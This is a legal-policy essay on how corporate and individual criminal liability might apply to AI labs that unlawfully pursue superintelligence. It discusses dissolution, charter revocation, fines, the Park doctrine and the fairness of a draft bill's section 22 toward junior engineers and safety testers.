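If the penalty for a company is dissolution, Congress would have to decide who carries it out. American companies are usually chartered by a state. Many large ones are chartered in Delaware, where the attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of a company that abuses its powers. Federal criminal courts have no general power to dissolve a state-chartered company, so Congress would need to create one.

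Congress could instead take away a company's permission to work on AI. According to Stan, any company that builds or sells advanced AI after the pause would need a charter from the new department. The penalty could be modeled on banking law, which lets federal regulators revoke the charter of a national bank convicted of money laundering. Losing a charter would be much milder than dissolution for a conglomerate, which could still sell advertising and phones. The penalty would have no effect on a lab convicted during the pause, before the department had issued any charters.

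A very large fine could have much the same effect as dissolution. The federal Sentencing Guidelines require the judge to set a fine large enough to take all of a company's net assets if it operated primarily for a criminal purpose or primarily by criminal means. A start-up founded to build superintelligence might meet that test, but a conglomerate with one prohibited project would not.

Dissolving a lab would not by itself remove the danger. When a company closes, a liquidator normally sells its assets to pay its creditors, and the most valuable asset might be the model's weights. A competitor could buy them and hire the staff. The sponsors would need to combine a corporate death penalty, whatever they mean by the term, with an order to destroy the model.

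### Should companies face criminal charges at all?

In *Corporate Criminal Liability*, Smith (2022) argues for abolishing criminal charges against companies. He would prosecute the guilty employees and leave the company to stronger civil regulation. His main argument is that American law treats businesses differently from other organisations. When Congress set out to destroy organised crime in 1970, it made the members of crime syndicates liable, not the syndicates. Federal prosecutors can charge police officers who violate people's rights, but the government reforms police departments through civil suits. The government also prosecuted Jimmy Hoffa, president of the Teamsters union, and later used civil suits to free unions from the Mafia.

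Smith concedes that a crime syndicate is an imperfect comparison, partly because it has no assets in its own name to pay a fine. Police departments are a closer comparison because they have budgets and a chain of command. But he exaggerates how unusual it is to punish an organisation that isn't a business. In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld a $700,000 fine against the United Mine Workers for criminal contempt, after the union defied a court order over a strike. In 2007 an English jury convicted the office of the Metropolitan Police Commissioner of a health and safety offence over the shooting of Jean Charles de Menezes, whom officers had mistaken for a suicide bomber. The judge fined the office £175,000.

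The fine in the de Menezes case does support another of Smith's objections, that the punishment falls on people who did nothing wrong. Taxpayers funded the police, so they paid the fine. A company's shareholders also pay when it is fined. If a $1 billion fine reduced OpenAI's value by the same amount, for example, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation would lose $260 million on its 26 per cent stake.

One reply is that shareholders would have gained if the crime had succeeded, and they can't fairly expect to keep the profits while somebody else bears the losses. This justifies taking the profits, but it justifies further punishment less well. The objection also has less force at AI labs than at most companies because many researchers own shares in their employer, so part of the fine would fall on the people who did the work, though not in proportion to their guilt.

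### Does a conviction destroy a company?

Many prosecutors became wary of charging large companies after the collapse of Arthur Andersen, in which thousands of people who had nothing to do with Enron lost their jobs. Gabriel Markoff tested whether such collapses were typical in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013). He used a database of convicted organisations compiled by Brandon Garrett, an American law professor, to identify 54 publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010. He found that none had failed because of its conviction.

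This is good evidence that a large company can usually survive a conviction, but weaker evidence that prosecutors were wrong to spare the companies they did, because they may have offered settlements to the very companies a conviction would have destroyed. Markoff did not study companies like Andersen, which was a private partnership. Its business depended on trust in its audits, and its clients could quickly find another auditor.

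An AI lab's customers might be more likely than Andersen's to stay if its models still worked, but its staff could leave as quickly as Andersen's clients did. OpenAI's staff threatened to leave when the board removed Altman. Markoff's result should partly reassure a prosecutor worried about innocent employees, but it also means that a legislature can't rely on a conviction to close a guilty lab.

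### Do executives escape?

For *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015), Garrett collected 306 deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements that federal prosecutors made with companies between 2001 and 2014, and checked whether prosecutors had also charged anyone who worked there. They had done so in 104 cases, or 34 per cent, charging 414 people in all, most of whom were not senior executives.

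These figures do not show that guilty people escaped in the other two-thirds of cases. Some suspects may have been abroad, the evidence may have been too weak to convince a jury, or perhaps no single person committed the whole offence. But respondeat superior normally requires a guilty employee, so it is troubling that prosecutors so often accepted a company's admission without charging any employee. In Britain, the Serious Fraud Office has hardly ever convicted an individual after such an agreement.

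Garrett's data end in 2014, and the Department of Justice has since strengthened its guidance. Under it, prosecutors should pursue provable charges against individuals, especially senior officers, even if the company offers to plead guilty. A settlement with the company should not normally protect individuals from prosecution. Prosecutors who want to settle before finishing their investigation of individuals must explain in writing what work remains and get approval from a senior official.

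The guidance also gives companies credit for helping to identify wrongdoers. This is useful to investigators, but it gives executives a reason to blame someone junior. At an AI lab, the most convenient person to blame might be a researcher who once wrote to a friend about wanting to build superintelligence.

### From the company's guilt to the individual's

A chief executive who trains a superintelligence on purpose is guilty under ordinary law. Legislatures need special rules mainly for senior people who let the company commit the offence without clearly taking part.

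British statutes commonly make officers liable alongside the company through a consent-or-connivance clause. Under section 14 of the Bribery Act, for example, a senior officer who consents to or connives in the company's bribery is also guilty. Officers consent if they know about the offence and agree to it, and connive if they know about it and silently let it continue. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 also covers officers whose neglect led to the company's offence.

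Such clauses normally cover only senior people. The defendant in *R v Boal* (1992) was the assistant general manager of Foyles, a London bookshop, and had been in charge while his boss was on holiday. Inspectors found serious breaches of the fire regulations, and he pleaded guilty as a "manager" of the company. The Court of Appeal quashed his convictions because the clause was meant for people with real power over the company's policy. A research lead with 40 staff might escape liability for the same reason.

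American courts go further for some offences. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), a company in Buffalo repackaged drugs and shipped some that were mislabelled or below standard strength. The jury convicted the company's president but could not agree about the company. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction five to four, although nobody had proved that he knew about the shipments. The majority thought Congress had preferred to put the risk on people with a "responsible relation" to a public danger rather than on the public.

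*United States v. Park* (1975) applied this responsible corporate officer doctrine to a much bigger business. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees and 874 stores. Inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse, and evidence of rodents when they returned a few months later. Acme pleaded guilty, but Park argued that he had delegated sanitation to people he trusted. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation, and he had not done so. Park already knew of similar problems at the company's Philadelphia warehouse, so he had reason to doubt that delegating was working. An officer can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

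The doctrine would suit an offence such as exceeding a limit on computing power without permission. If Larkfield's chief executive could have stopped an illegal run, a prosecutor would not need to prove that she knew about it. The doctrine would not suit an offence of purposely building superintelligence, because a court would be convicting her of a purpose she might never have had.

The size of the penalty also affects whether a court would apply *Park*. Park's fine was $250. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two executives of an Iowa egg company whose eggs had given thousands of people salmonella, but one of the three judges dissented. The Supreme Court said in *Staples v. United States* (1994) that a possible ten-year sentence was a reason to presume that Congress wanted proof of a guilty mind. A court would be very reluctant to apply *Park* to an offence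 with a maximum sentence of 20 years unless Congress clearly told it to.

### Section 22 and the junior engineer

Section 22 of ControlAI's draft covers far more people than a consent-or-connivance clause. It applies to any individual who is wholly or partly responsible for another person's offence, or who takes part in activities that constitute or contribute to it. The section treats that individual as having committed the offence too.

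The individual has a defence if they can show that:

1. they had no intention of taking part in activities that would or might amount or contribute to an offence;
2. they could not reasonably have known that they were doing so; and
3. they took all reasonable steps to make sure that they were not.

The word "and" means that all of these must be true. Someone who honestly didn't know, but should have, has no defence.

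Suppose a junior engineer at Larkfield replaces faulty chips. In variant A, the chief executive secretly uses a training run to pursue superintelligence, and section 250 makes Larkfield guilty. The engineer's repairs contributed to the run, so section 22 treats her as guilty of the same offence, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. She had no forbidden intention and no way of knowing what the run was for, but she took no steps to find out. If she had asked for the approval form, she would have read the chief executive's lie about a coding product. A sensible court would probably decide that someone in her job could not reasonably be expected to do more, but she would still have to stand trial.

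A safety tester could be worse off. Suppose her tests show that the model may be approaching superintelligence. She warns her managers, who ignore her, and she stays to keep testing. Although she had done more than anyone else to prevent the offence, she could not use the defence if a court decided that her tests contributed to the project, because she knew what the work might lead to. A colleague who had avoided learning anything about the model would also have trouble using the defence, but would not be barred from it.

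A supporter of section 22 could reply that a lab can't build superintelligence without engineers. If each of them had to ask what a training run was for, a chief executive would find it harder to deceive them all. The court must also consider an offender's role and level of control when sentencing, and the draft sets no minimum term. But an engineer given a light sentence would still have a conviction for one of the most serious offences in English law, and the threat of conviction might drive careful people out of the labs first.

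English judges might make the defence easier to use. In *R v Lambert* (2001), which concerned a drug offence with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, most of the Law Lords thought that human rights law allowed them to read a similar burden of proof narrowly. The defendant would only have to produce some evidence for the defence, and the prosecution would then have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. If judges did the same with section 22, the engineer would be much safer, but the tester would not, because the prosecution could easily prove that she knew.

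Section 24 gives the tester some help. It requires the Home Secretary to set up a whistle-blowing scheme, which would give immunity to people who report in good faith and have taken reasonable steps to prevent a breach. However, the immunity is from prosecution "under this Part", meaning Part 4 of the draft, and the main offence is in Part 2. The tester could argue that section 22, which makes her liable, is in Part 4, but she should not have to rely on that argument. Employees could also be guilty of the offence for up to three months with no scheme to protect them, because the Act would come into force three months after royal assent but the Home Secretary would have six months to make the scheme.

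As drafted, section 22 is unfair to junior staff. Changing "and" to "or" would make it too lenient on senior staff, because a reckless chief executive could escape by showing only that she never intended to take part in an offence. A better solution would use the definition in section 17, under which the court must consider whether an offender was a director or had a significant role in managing a substantial part of the activities. Parliament could keep the three-part defence for those people and require prosecutors to prove that anyone else knew of the offence or consciously ignored the risk of it. It would also need a separate defence for employees who promptly report what they find, since otherwise the safety tester would still be guilty.
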